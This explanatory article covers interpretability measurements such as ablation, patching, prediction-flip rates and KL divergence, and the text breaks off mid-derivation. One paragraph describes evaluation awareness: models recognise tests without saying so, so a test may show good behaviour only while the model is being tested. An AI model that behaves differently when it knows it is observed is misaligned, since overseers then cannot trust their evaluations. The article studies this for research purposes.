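# Measuring what a model component does when the model has no output for that function

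## What does it mean to measure a component whose function has no output?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. Much of the field relies on experiments in which a researcher changes a single part of a network while it runs and measures how much some number changes. The number is easy to choose if the part helps with a task that has right and wrong answers. But often the part seems to do something else, such as keep track of which words are nouns, and the network never outputs anything about this that a researcher could mark right or wrong.

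### From activations to probabilities

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a test subject, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. Between the text and the probabilities lie the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each token has its own running vector of activations, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this for layer $l$ and token position $t$ as

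$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m$ is what its MLP block (multi-layer perceptron) adds. After the last layer the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix. The result is one number for each token in the vocabulary, that token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $\pi$ into probabilities:

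$$p_i = \frac{e^{\pi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, $\pi_i - \pi_j = \ln(p_i/p_j)$.

A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can change separately, whether a whole layer or a part inside one. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each of twelve layers. An MLP block transforms the information at each position independently. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and a neuron's activation is a single number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

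The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Many researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and projecting the current activations onto it gives its strength at that moment. A learned feature is usually also a direction, found by an algorithm that splits activations into many reusable pieces.

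### Changing a component and reading the effect

Researchers intervene on components in three main ways.

Ablation aims to remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, its average over many texts, or its value on some other input. The choice of value can distort the result.

Patching replaces the activation with one recorded on a carefully chosen second input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt while the researcher stores its activations, then a corrupted prompt that differs in some key detail. Finally, it processes the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by the stored clean value. If the clean answer comes back, that activation was enough to restore it. Researchers can also copy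 activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see what breaks. The two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) add $\alpha \, m_\ell \, \hat v_\ell$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, where $\hat v_\ell$ is the direction scaled to length one, $m_\ell$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength. A strength of 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as a typical activation vector at that layer.

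The same expression gives the effect of all three. Let $R$ be the readout, the quantity a researcher compares before and after. For an input $x$ and a component $C$, the causal effect is

$$E = R\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C = \tilde c)\big) - R(x)$$

The "do" notation comes from causal statistics and means that the researcher forces $C$ to take the value $\tilde c$ and lets everything downstream recompute. McGrath and colleagues use the logit of the model's top token as $R$ and call the result the total effect. The formula doesn't restrict $R$, which could be a logit, a test score or a count of polite words. What the experiment can show about a function depends on the choice of $R$.

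### John and Mary

One sentence has served as the standard exercise since Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, took it apart in GPT-2 small. In the version that Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps one name, so that Mary gives the bag and the next word should be "John". The readout is the logit difference:

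$$R = \pi_{\text{Mary}} - \pi_{\text{John}}$$

Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, or odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching one head into the corrupted run raises it to 1.5. The patch has restored 4.5 of the 6 units between the two runs, or 75%.

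This simple score works because the function, picking out the person who is not doing the giving, has an answer in the vocabulary and there is a natural wrong answer to compare it with. The right answer is even a single token, which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives as one reason for choosing the task. A model that had lost only this function would still produce a name, but little would make "Mary" likelier than "John". The subtraction therefore removes much of what is unrelated to the function. Nanda lists other computations that probably run on the same sentence: recognising English, working out that a name comes next, and raising the odds of any name already mentioned. These should lift "Mary" and "John" about equally, so they cancel. Some effects do not cancel on a single prompt. John is the more common name, and one fixed term in GPT-2 small favours it by about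 1 logit. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the roles reversed corrects for this.

Subtracting logits also has an advantage over subtracting probabilities. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

Even in the easy case, damage can still raise the score as if it had restored the function. Wiping out all the logits on the corrupted prompt would bring the difference from −3 to 0, which counts as 50% restored, and Nanda warns about this.

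Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in GPT-2 small as finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and producing the one that remains. Only the last step is easy to measure, because only it has an output. They attribute the detection of repeated names to a group of "duplicate token heads", and no token in the vocabulary means "this name has occurred before". They could still study those heads because the detection contributes to an answer that they could score.

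### Three functions with no answer to score

Many functions do not feed into a single answer of that kind. For example, a model that predicts the next word has good reason to distinguish the verb in "they book" from the noun in "the book", but it outputs a word such as "a", "is" or "was", never the part of speech. A researcher could compare the logits of "a" and "is" after "book", but that comparison also reflects meaning, tense and word frequency. Adding up the probability of every noun does not help either, because the sum describes the next word and the function concerns the word just read. The natural benchmark for a word predictor is how well it predicts words, but almost everything in the network contributes to that. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers, mostly between 2016 and 2019, found many kinds of such information in activations, including syntactic categories. These findings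 do not establish whether a model such as BERT, which predicts blanked-out words, uses the information.

Emotions have names in the vocabulary, but counting those names is not a reliable way to detect an emotion concept at work. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to situations in which nobody names the emotion, such as a message from a user who has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. A good reply to that message may be calm and practical and contain no word for despair, so a word count would miss the function. It would also give a false positive when a model merely quotes a definition. Steering with these directions also shifts which of two activities the model prefers. That is an effect on an output, but a preference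 between activities has no correct value, and many things besides emotion influence it.

The third function is recognizing a test, which matters because a test is worthless if the model behaves well only when tested. The natural output would be a remark that the prompt looks like a test, but models rarely make one. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another model grade the replies for signs of awareness. For each model, at least 93.9% of replies showed none. Yet in all six, a direction in the activations separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models, when asked, sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. But this doesn't show whether the same computation runs when the model is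 doing another task and nobody has raised the subject. A safety benchmark is no better as a measure, because a component that changes how often a model refuses harmful requests may act on refusal directly rather than through recognition of the test.

### Mattering, and mattering for the proposed reason

If changing a component changes what the model does, the component matters, but not necessarily because of the function a researcher has proposed for it. For example, a head might carry both a word's part of speech and its position in the sentence. Ablating the head removes both, so if next-word prediction then gets worse, the head matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether part of speech had anything to do with it.

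Even when a task has right answers, showing that a component matters does not show what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, looked for heads behind clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (units of natural logarithm), making that answer about six and a half times less likely. The largest drop on any other type of prompt was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. To test whether this head carries the instruction to add, Quirke copied its activation from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the copied activation came from a problem with the same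 operation as the target. The head was therefore carrying something broad about the prompt, and its importance did not come from the operation. Quirke writes that the ablation screen finds useful targets but "does not tell us why they matter".

Li and Subramani measured the same gap across six tasks and five models. For each task, they ablated the components that an automatic method had selected as responsible, then compared the drop in accuracy on that task with the average drop from ablating the components selected for the other tasks. When the components were heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the selection method. Most of the components that mattered for one task also mattered for the others. With single neurons, the difference was 26.8 or 29.4 points, although few of those neurons recurred from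 one example of a task to the next.

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that five heads in GPT-2 small affected a word-copying task by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. The heads clearly matter for the task, but their advantage on copying over arithmetic was weak, and it shrank in a larger rerun. Huang therefore declines to say that the heads "compute induction", the usual name for this sort of copying.

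Closing the gap takes a different type of evidence. Wang and colleagues found that three "name mover" heads had a large effect on the logit difference, then tested whether those heads copy names. The heads attend mainly to the correct name, and feeding a name through a head's weights puts that name among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Neither measurement uses the logit difference, so they are separate evidence about what the heads do.

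A component's role is harder to measure when its function has no output. In the John and Mary example, the readout measures the function's own output, so an effect on it has fewer rival explanations. Without such a readout, researchers fall back on general measures of change, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that any component a model needs for fluent text will affect a readout that depends on the text. *Position* (2026) uses the term "metric sufficiency" for the assumption that the number a researcher records reflects the causal property of interest. Arguments about part of speech, emotion or test recognition rest mostly on that assumption.

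Two of the candidate readouts can be used without a theory of what the component does. The flip rate is the share of cases in which an intervention changes the model's top choice. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the intervention moves the whole output distribution from the original.

The other four bring the proposed function in:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read the property from activations, and its accuracy before and after an intervention stands in for the missing output.
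- Erasure changes the activations until a probe can no longer read the property, and the readout is what then happens to the model's ordinary predictions.
- Researchers can also work out which other outputs should change if the hypothesis is true, and in which direction: a model that has lost the difference between "they book" and "the book" should put the wrong sort of word next.
- A behavioural battery collects many such tests, and includes some that should stay exactly as they were.

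## What does a prediction-flip rate show?

A flip rate counts how often an intervention changes a model's top choice, which can be a next token, an option in a multiple-choice exam or the class of an image. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's ordinary choice on case $i$ and $\tilde y_i$ its choice after the intervention, the flip rate over $N$ cases is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde y_i \neq \hat y_i\right]$$

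The bracketed term is 1 when the two choices differ and 0 when they agree. If ablating a head changes the most likely next word on 70 of 1,000 prompts, the head's flip rate is 7%. The formula doesn't include a correct answer, so a researcher can use it even for a function such as tracking parts of speech. The result is also easy to interpret because it is the share of decisions that changed.

### From churn to ablation

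The count was used to compare classifiers before it was applied to model components. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, defined it for successive versions of a classifier and called it churn. In their example, version A is right 90% of the time and version B 91%. Churn is 1% if B keeps all of A's correct answers and fixes one more case in a hundred, but 19% if the two versions make their mistakes on entirely different cases, even though accuracy rises by one point either way. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on resampled data from nine chemistry datasets. Two retrained classifiers differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but their predictions differed on about 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples.

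Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied the count to attention weights inside a model. These are the shares, adding up to 1, in which the model mixes information from different parts of a text. Researchers often took a large weight as a sign that the model relied on that part. Serrano and Smith took classifiers that sort texts by topic or star rating, set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. They then repeated the test with a random weight instead. Across four datasets, removing the largest weight changed the decision when removing the random one didn't in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts. The reverse happened in less than 3%. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. One likely reason is that several sentences can each reveal the topic.

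They also removed weights one at a time, largest first, until the decision flipped. If another order flips the decision with fewer removals, a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. In 10 of the 16 models that read words in context, removing weights in order of gradient (how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight) took fewer removals for more than half of the texts. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, say that results like these led researchers to move from inspecting attention weights to ablating heads.

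In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) also intervened on neurons in language models and recorded how often the top next token changed. This flip rate rose in the final layer of every model family, was much higher in Llama models than in the others, and was lower after fine-tuning.

Some papers use a narrower definition. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies and counted only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised its multiple-choice figures by 20% to 40%. Unlike the formula above, this definition requires an answer key.

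### How margins determine flips

Whether a case flips depends on how far the intervention pushes against the top choice and on how far ahead that choice was. Let $a$ be the top choice, $\pi_j$ the logit of option $j$, and $\Delta_j$ the amount by which the intervention changes that logit. Option $j$ overtakes $a$ when

$$\Delta_j - \Delta_a > \pi_a - \pi_j$$

The left side is the push towards $j$. The right side is the lead that $a$ had over $j$, which is the margin when $j$ is the runner-up. A push of 0.4 logits towards the runner-up therefore flips a prediction with a margin of 0.3, but a push of 4 does not flip one with a margin of 5. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves for image classifiers that whenever a prediction flips, the margin was at most the absolute change in the winning logit plus the largest absolute change in any other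 logit.

The flip rate therefore depends heavily on the test set. Suppose ablating a head reduces the top prediction's margin over the runner-up by 0.4 logits in every case. If 30% of the test cases have margins below 0.4, the flip rate is 30%. If only 2% do, the flip rate is 2%, even though the head's effect is the same. The high rate in Llama models could mean that their neurons have larger effects, or only that more of their predictions had small margins.

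Rounding errors are a good check on this account because they change logits by tiny amounts unrelated to any function. A computer may add numbers in a different order when a prompt shares a batch with others, which changes the last digits of the logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the gap between the top two tokens was below 0.05 logits, which was true of only 4.3% of all positions. They then fine-tuned models to widen this gap. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, flips fell by 35% even though the largest rounding errors stayed the same.

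Larger disturbances, such as irrelevant text added to the prompt, also mostly flip answers with small margins, as *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) shows for models that take both images and text. Easier tests also produce fewer flips. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit compression method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, a hard exam covering many subjects, and 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

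Even large pushes can give very different rates. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an image classifier to recognise 70 families of aircraft and split its activations into learned features. For each of eight features, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and blurred the area around each patch. Four of the eight show how loosely the flip rate follows the average fall in margin:

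| What the feature mainly responds to | Mean fall in margin (logits) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flap housings under the wing | 6.29 | 54% |
| Rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 | 5.69 | 4% |
| Rear landing gear of the Dash 8 | 5.40 | 24% |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | 4.80 | 38% |

The margins for the 737 and the Dash 8 fell by similar amounts, yet predictions flipped six times as often on the Dash 8 images. Either different starting margins or a drop concentrated in a few images would explain this.

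### What a low flip rate can hide

Sharma also suppressed the features directly, leaving the images intact. The margin fell by 0.113 logits on average, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen features. No predictions flipped in either condition, so the flip rate alone doesn't distinguish the selected features from the random ones. At a larger scale, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports that deleting layers from a small decision model changed its probabilities substantially while most top choices stayed the same.

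A prediction-flip rate misses effects that leave the top token unchanged. An ablation that raises the logits of both leading candidates by 3 preserves their order, though it lowers the probability of every other token. If a component was reducing the top token's lead, removing it widens that lead and cannot cause a flip. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have found attention heads of this sort, which consistently lower a model's performance.

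A threshold also makes it hard to tell how much each component contributes. Suppose a model's top choice leads by 2.5 logits and three heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead. Removing any one head doesn't change the prediction. If a researcher removes all three in turn, the prediction flips at the third removal, regardless of the order. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete score can make real contributors look unimportant, or make one of many look like the only one that matters. They recommend continuous scores for finding components, but accept discrete scores for confirming a result when checking whether the model still gets the answer right.

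### Floor and ceiling effects

Accuracy has a related problem at both ends of its scale. If a model gets every answer wrong, no ablation can lower its score, which is called a floor effect. Near 100% there is a ceiling effect, because an ablation may reduce the model's confidence without making any of its answers wrong. Huang encountered both effects with GPT-2 small, which scored 0.0% on arithmetic and 99.5% on word copying.

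Graded scores avoid the problem because they have no threshold. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right answer from 90% to 50% and the runner-up reaches only 30%, accuracy stays the same but the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats. If the model was already wrong and the probability of the right answer drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the log-probability falls by 2.3 nats. Log-probability flattens out when the right answer already has nearly all the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because it can keep growing there.

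A flip rate that counts every change can detect an effect even when accuracy is already at its floor, because one wrong answer can replace another. But if the test has an answer key, a changed answer must be wrong before the intervention, after it, or both, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. This limit gives the 19% in the churn example. Similarly, if a model scores 99% before an ablation and 98% after it, at most 3% of its answers changed.

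*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses a similar cap for tests that reorder multiple-choice options. Even among results where the cap imposed no real limit, flip rates fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation of −0.881). A difference in flip rate between a strong and a weak model may therefore partly reflect how good they are at the test.

### Flips with other causes

When two logits are almost equal, the top choice can change even if no component was altered. How often this happens depends heavily on the number format. In another run of the batching test on 32,640 positions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 flips in bfloat16 (a coarse 16-bit format common in language models), 45 in the finer float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. An ablation study in bfloat16 could therefore find a flip rate of about 1% just because the ordinary and ablated runs used different batch sizes. The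 effect of batching can also depend on text length. With one version of the model, batching changed more than half of the margins at 256 tokens and none at 512.

Free generation makes this much worse, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, so after one flip the two runs are continuing different texts. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, about 26% of 300-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts will contain a flip. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) put 3,380 benchmark questions to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that always picked its most likely token. Restarting the program changed the generated text for 24.56% of the questions and changed whether the answer was correct for 1.38%. In one maths problem, switching on a feature that reuses earlier computation left the first 46% of the text unchanged, but then one extra word appeared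 and the solution ended at 13 instead of the correct 26.

Researchers can avoid this chain reaction by giving both runs the same fixed text and comparing the top choice at each position, as Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did, but they then don't observe what the altered model would write by itself.

An ablation can also stop the model from answering in the expected format. A model that should reply with A, B, C or D may instead produce a line break or repeat the question. Either reply counts as a flip but doesn't show which option the model now ranks highest.

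### What to report beside the count

The most useful addition to a flip rate is the margin before and after the intervention. The margin can fall by 0.1 logits or by 5 logits without flipping any predictions, and those are very different results. Sorting the flips by starting margin also shows whether the intervention changed only near-ties or also changed confident predictions.

Continuous measures also need fewer cases than flip rates. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide a recommendation between two patients, then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds. They counted a flip when the second patient's probability rose above 0.5. With 20 runs per condition, they expected to measure the average shift in probability to within about 0.01 in the most sensitive conditions. They chose the sample size to measure that shift because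 measuring flip rates precisely would have taken impractically many runs. For example, ten flips in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

The direction of flips matters too. When Rane stored the model's attention data in 8-bit numbers, 63 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong, so accuracy hardly moved. Dutta and colleagues explain this kind of balance by how far the model's top option leads. On MMLU, the top option of Llama-2 70B led by 0.758 in probability when it was right and by 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. Compressing the model to 4 bits changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became right. Flips in the two directions can therefore balance without a component that helps on some questions and harms on others.

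Without an answer key, a researcher can still state in advance which way they expect the output to change. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) does this for edits to a scenario, such as removing the cost of an action, and reports a "predicted flip rate" that includes only changes in that direction.

Malformed replies should be reported separately. If 40 of 100 replies are malformed after an ablation and 6 of the other 60 have changed, the flip rate is 46% when malformed replies count as flips and 10% when they are dropped. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* divides by the number of replies that a program could parse and reports that number for each model and edit. Comparing only the logits of A, B, C and D hides malformed replies, because one of the four letters always has the highest logit of the four. Reporting the letters' combined probability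 as well helps reveal the problem. If it falls from 98% to 1%, the model has largely stopped answering in the required form.

The last addition is a matched control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected features lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine random features that were active about as often and as strongly lowered it to 93.6%, on average over 20 such sets. Every answer was correct before ablation, so the flip rates were 81.6% and 6.4%.

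A rerun with nothing changed shows how many flips come from arithmetic alone, and a comparison with random components does not replace it. One rerun may not be enough. Rane compared three restarts of the same setup in pairs and found 25 to 62 changed results per pair. The restarts matched exactly when the software kept the arithmetic independent of the batch.

### Which function changed?

Suppose an experiment passes all these checks. Ablating a head flips 12% of next-word predictions, ablating matched heads flips 2%, reruns flip none, and the text remains fluent. The head clearly matters more than comparable heads on these prompts. Evidence of this kind was enough for Serrano and Smith, who asked whether a large attention weight marks something important to the decision. Dutta and colleagues also treat flips only as a warning that two models behave differently.

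But the count does not show which function the ablation disturbed. If the top prediction after "they book" changes from "a" to "is", the count rises by one, whether the model stopped distinguishing the verb "book" from the noun or lost information about the word "they".

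## What does KL divergence show, and how does it relate to flips?

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares all of a model's output probabilities before and after an intervention. It therefore registers changes that leave the top choice in place, which a flip rate misses. Suppose the unaltered model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$. Then

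$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the average drop in log-probability, after the model is altered, over tokens drawn from the unaltered model. For example, a divergence of 0.69 nats means that the altered model gives those tokens about half their original probability, on a geometric average. Like the flip rate, KL divergence can be computed without a correct answer.

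### A flip with almost no divergence, and the reverse

Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and an ablation changes their probabilities from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The top choice flips, but the divergence is tiny:

$$0.51\ln\frac{0.51}{0.49}+0.49\ln\frac{0.49}{0.51}\approx 0.0008$$

If the probabilities instead change from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.40), the first word still wins, yet the divergence is about 400 times as large:

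$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.60}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40}\approx 0.33$$

The near-tie flipped because a shift of 0.08 logits exceeded its margin of 0.04. The confident prediction did not flip because its margin of 2.9 logits was larger than the shift of 2.5.

The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping $p$ and $q$ raises the divergence for the confident prediction from 0.33 to 0.56 nats. The gap is much wider when the altered model favours tokens that the unaltered model gave almost no probability. Suppose the unaltered model gives a word a probability of one in a million, the altered model gives it one half, and both put the rest on a single other word. The divergence is then 0.69 nats in the usual direction and 6.2 in the other. Felicio (2026) weights by the unaltered model in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* because the question is how far that model's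 own decisions change, and the same reasoning applies to ablation.

For a text of $T$ tokens, researchers usually average over positions:

$$\overline{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

Like flip rates, KL divergence requires the same text in both runs up to each position. In most of Felicio's tests, the unaltered model writes a reply and both models then process it token by token, which is called teacher forcing.

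### A score for prompts with no right answer

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats the main argument for using KL divergence in patching experiments, which is that the metric applies to every task. A logit difference requires a right token and a wrong one, and a prompt such as "Imagine a future where humans have evolved to live underwater" has neither.

That prompt comes from *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), in which Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues studied how attention heads combine information. They recorded the size of each head's output while models wrote 100-token replies to prompts in six categories, including part-of-speech tagging and comforting someone after a loss. For each pair of heads, they estimated synergy, the information available only from the two together, and redundancy, the information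 available from either one alone. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant, and found the most synergistic mainly in the middle layers.

To find out whether synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured the average KL divergence on the unaltered model's replies. The divergence was larger than when they ablated heads in random order. This was true of all four models they tested, including one where they ablated "experts" (specialised sub-networks) instead of heads. They argue that KL divergence is particularly suitable here because open-ended prompts have no unambiguously correct reply.

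The larger divergence could partly reflect depth, because the heads in the random-order control come from every layer, while the most synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers. Random heads from those same layers would be a better control. The study also found that adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers, more than adding it to random or redundant heads. This supports the claim that the synergistic heads matter, though adding noise is a different intervention from ablation.

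Like KL divergence, average next-word loss can be computed on any text, but increases at some positions can cancel decreases at others. Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities that full and compressed models gave to the actual words of a text, and the differences looked like symmetric noise. Some words became more likely and others less likely, which left the average almost unchanged. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions cannot cancel.

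Parameter decomposition goes further and builds the comparison of outputs into its definition of importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each of a network's weight matrices into a sum of very simple matrices, or subcomponents. A subcomponent is causally unimportant on an input if a researcher can ablate it by any amount, in any combination with other unimportant ones, and the output stays the same. Each subcomponent $c$ has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and the altered weight matrix is

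$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,\vec U_c\vec V_c^{\top},\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\in[0,1]$$

If $g_c=1$, the multiplier $m_c$ is always 1 and the subcomponent is unchanged, while if $g_c=0$, the multiplier can be anything from 0 to 1. The definition requires the output to stay approximately the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$, and KL divergence is the suggested way to measure this for language models. Because there are infinitely many choices, the method samples them at random. It trains small networks to predict each $g_c$, with a penalty that pushes the values towards zero.

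The words "in any combination" are needed because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only removed them together would classify both as unimportant. Removing either alone shows that the output depends on it.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version of the method to a 67-million-parameter language model. The decomposition ended with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were causally important at each token position. Random sampling can miss the most damaging combinations of ablations, so they also searched for them deliberately. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. The worst permitted ablations therefore changed the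 output substantially, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search is not necessarily desirable.

A high causal importance shows that the model needs a subcomponent on a given input, but not what the subcomponent does there. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the texts on which each subcomponent is active and how subcomponents interact. They describe one interacting pair as a detector of "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". No token in the vocabulary stands for that function. The evidence for it came from the texts and interactions, and KL divergence alone could not have supplied it.

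### How much changed, but not what

KL divergence adds up changes over the whole vocabulary, so an ablation that damages grammar can score the same as one that damages topic tracking. Improvements also raise the divergence. If an ablation changes the probabilities of two words from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.95, 0.05) and the first word is right, the model has improved, but the divergence is 0.56 nats.

Felicio reports results from two methods of pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. On school maths problems, each method produced a KL divergence of about 0.10 nats, and both changed nearly the same share of top tokens. But one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

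A large divergence may also mean only that the model depends on the component for all fluent text. A researcher could try to check for this by comparing two sets of inputs. To test whether a head tracks parts of speech, for example, they could ablate it on sentences containing words such as "book" and "play", which can be nouns or verbs, and on matched sentences whose words have only one part of speech. A larger divergence on the ambiguous words would seem to support the hypothesis.

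That comparison works only if the model is about equally confident on both sets. Suppose an ablation shifts the gap between two words by 1 logit in favour of the second. The divergence is 0.12 nats if the model originally gave the words probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50, but only 0.007 nats if it gave them 0.99 and 0.01. If ambiguous words leave the model less sure of what comes next, almost any disturbance will produce a larger divergence on them, including one unrelated to parts of speech.

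Ablating random heads from the same layer on both sets helps to detect this problem. Consider some invented results:

| Ablated heads | KL on ambiguous words (nats) | KL on matched words (nats) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed part-of-speech head | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 4 |
| Random heads, average | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 4 |

The ratio is a better comparison than the difference because a stronger disturbance multiplies the divergence on both sets. The ratios are equal, so the proposed head may simply have a larger effect on everything, although the differences suggest that it specialises in ambiguous words.

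A ratio can be uninformative when the component does very little on the control inputs. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) tried to compare how much learned features contribute to specific tasks, including the John and Mary one, with how much they contribute to ordinary web text. The gradient-based estimates were about 0.01 on the tasks and 0.00000001 on the web text. Elimadi judged the ratio uninformative because the denominator was negligible in both models.

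With good controls, the comparison can show that a component matters more than usual on a certain kind of input. This is useful evidence of specificity, but any other difference between the two sets of inputs could also explain the result. For example, words that can be nouns or verbs may also be shorter, more common or more likely to appear in instructions. A researcher has to think of each such difference and match the sets on it.

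### Why gradient estimates of KL return zero

A simple approximation explains why confidence has such a large effect on the divergence. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which the intervention changes the logit of token $i$. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the new probabilities are

$$q_i=\frac{p_i e^{\Delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\Delta_j}}$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

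$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta}\right]-\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta]$$

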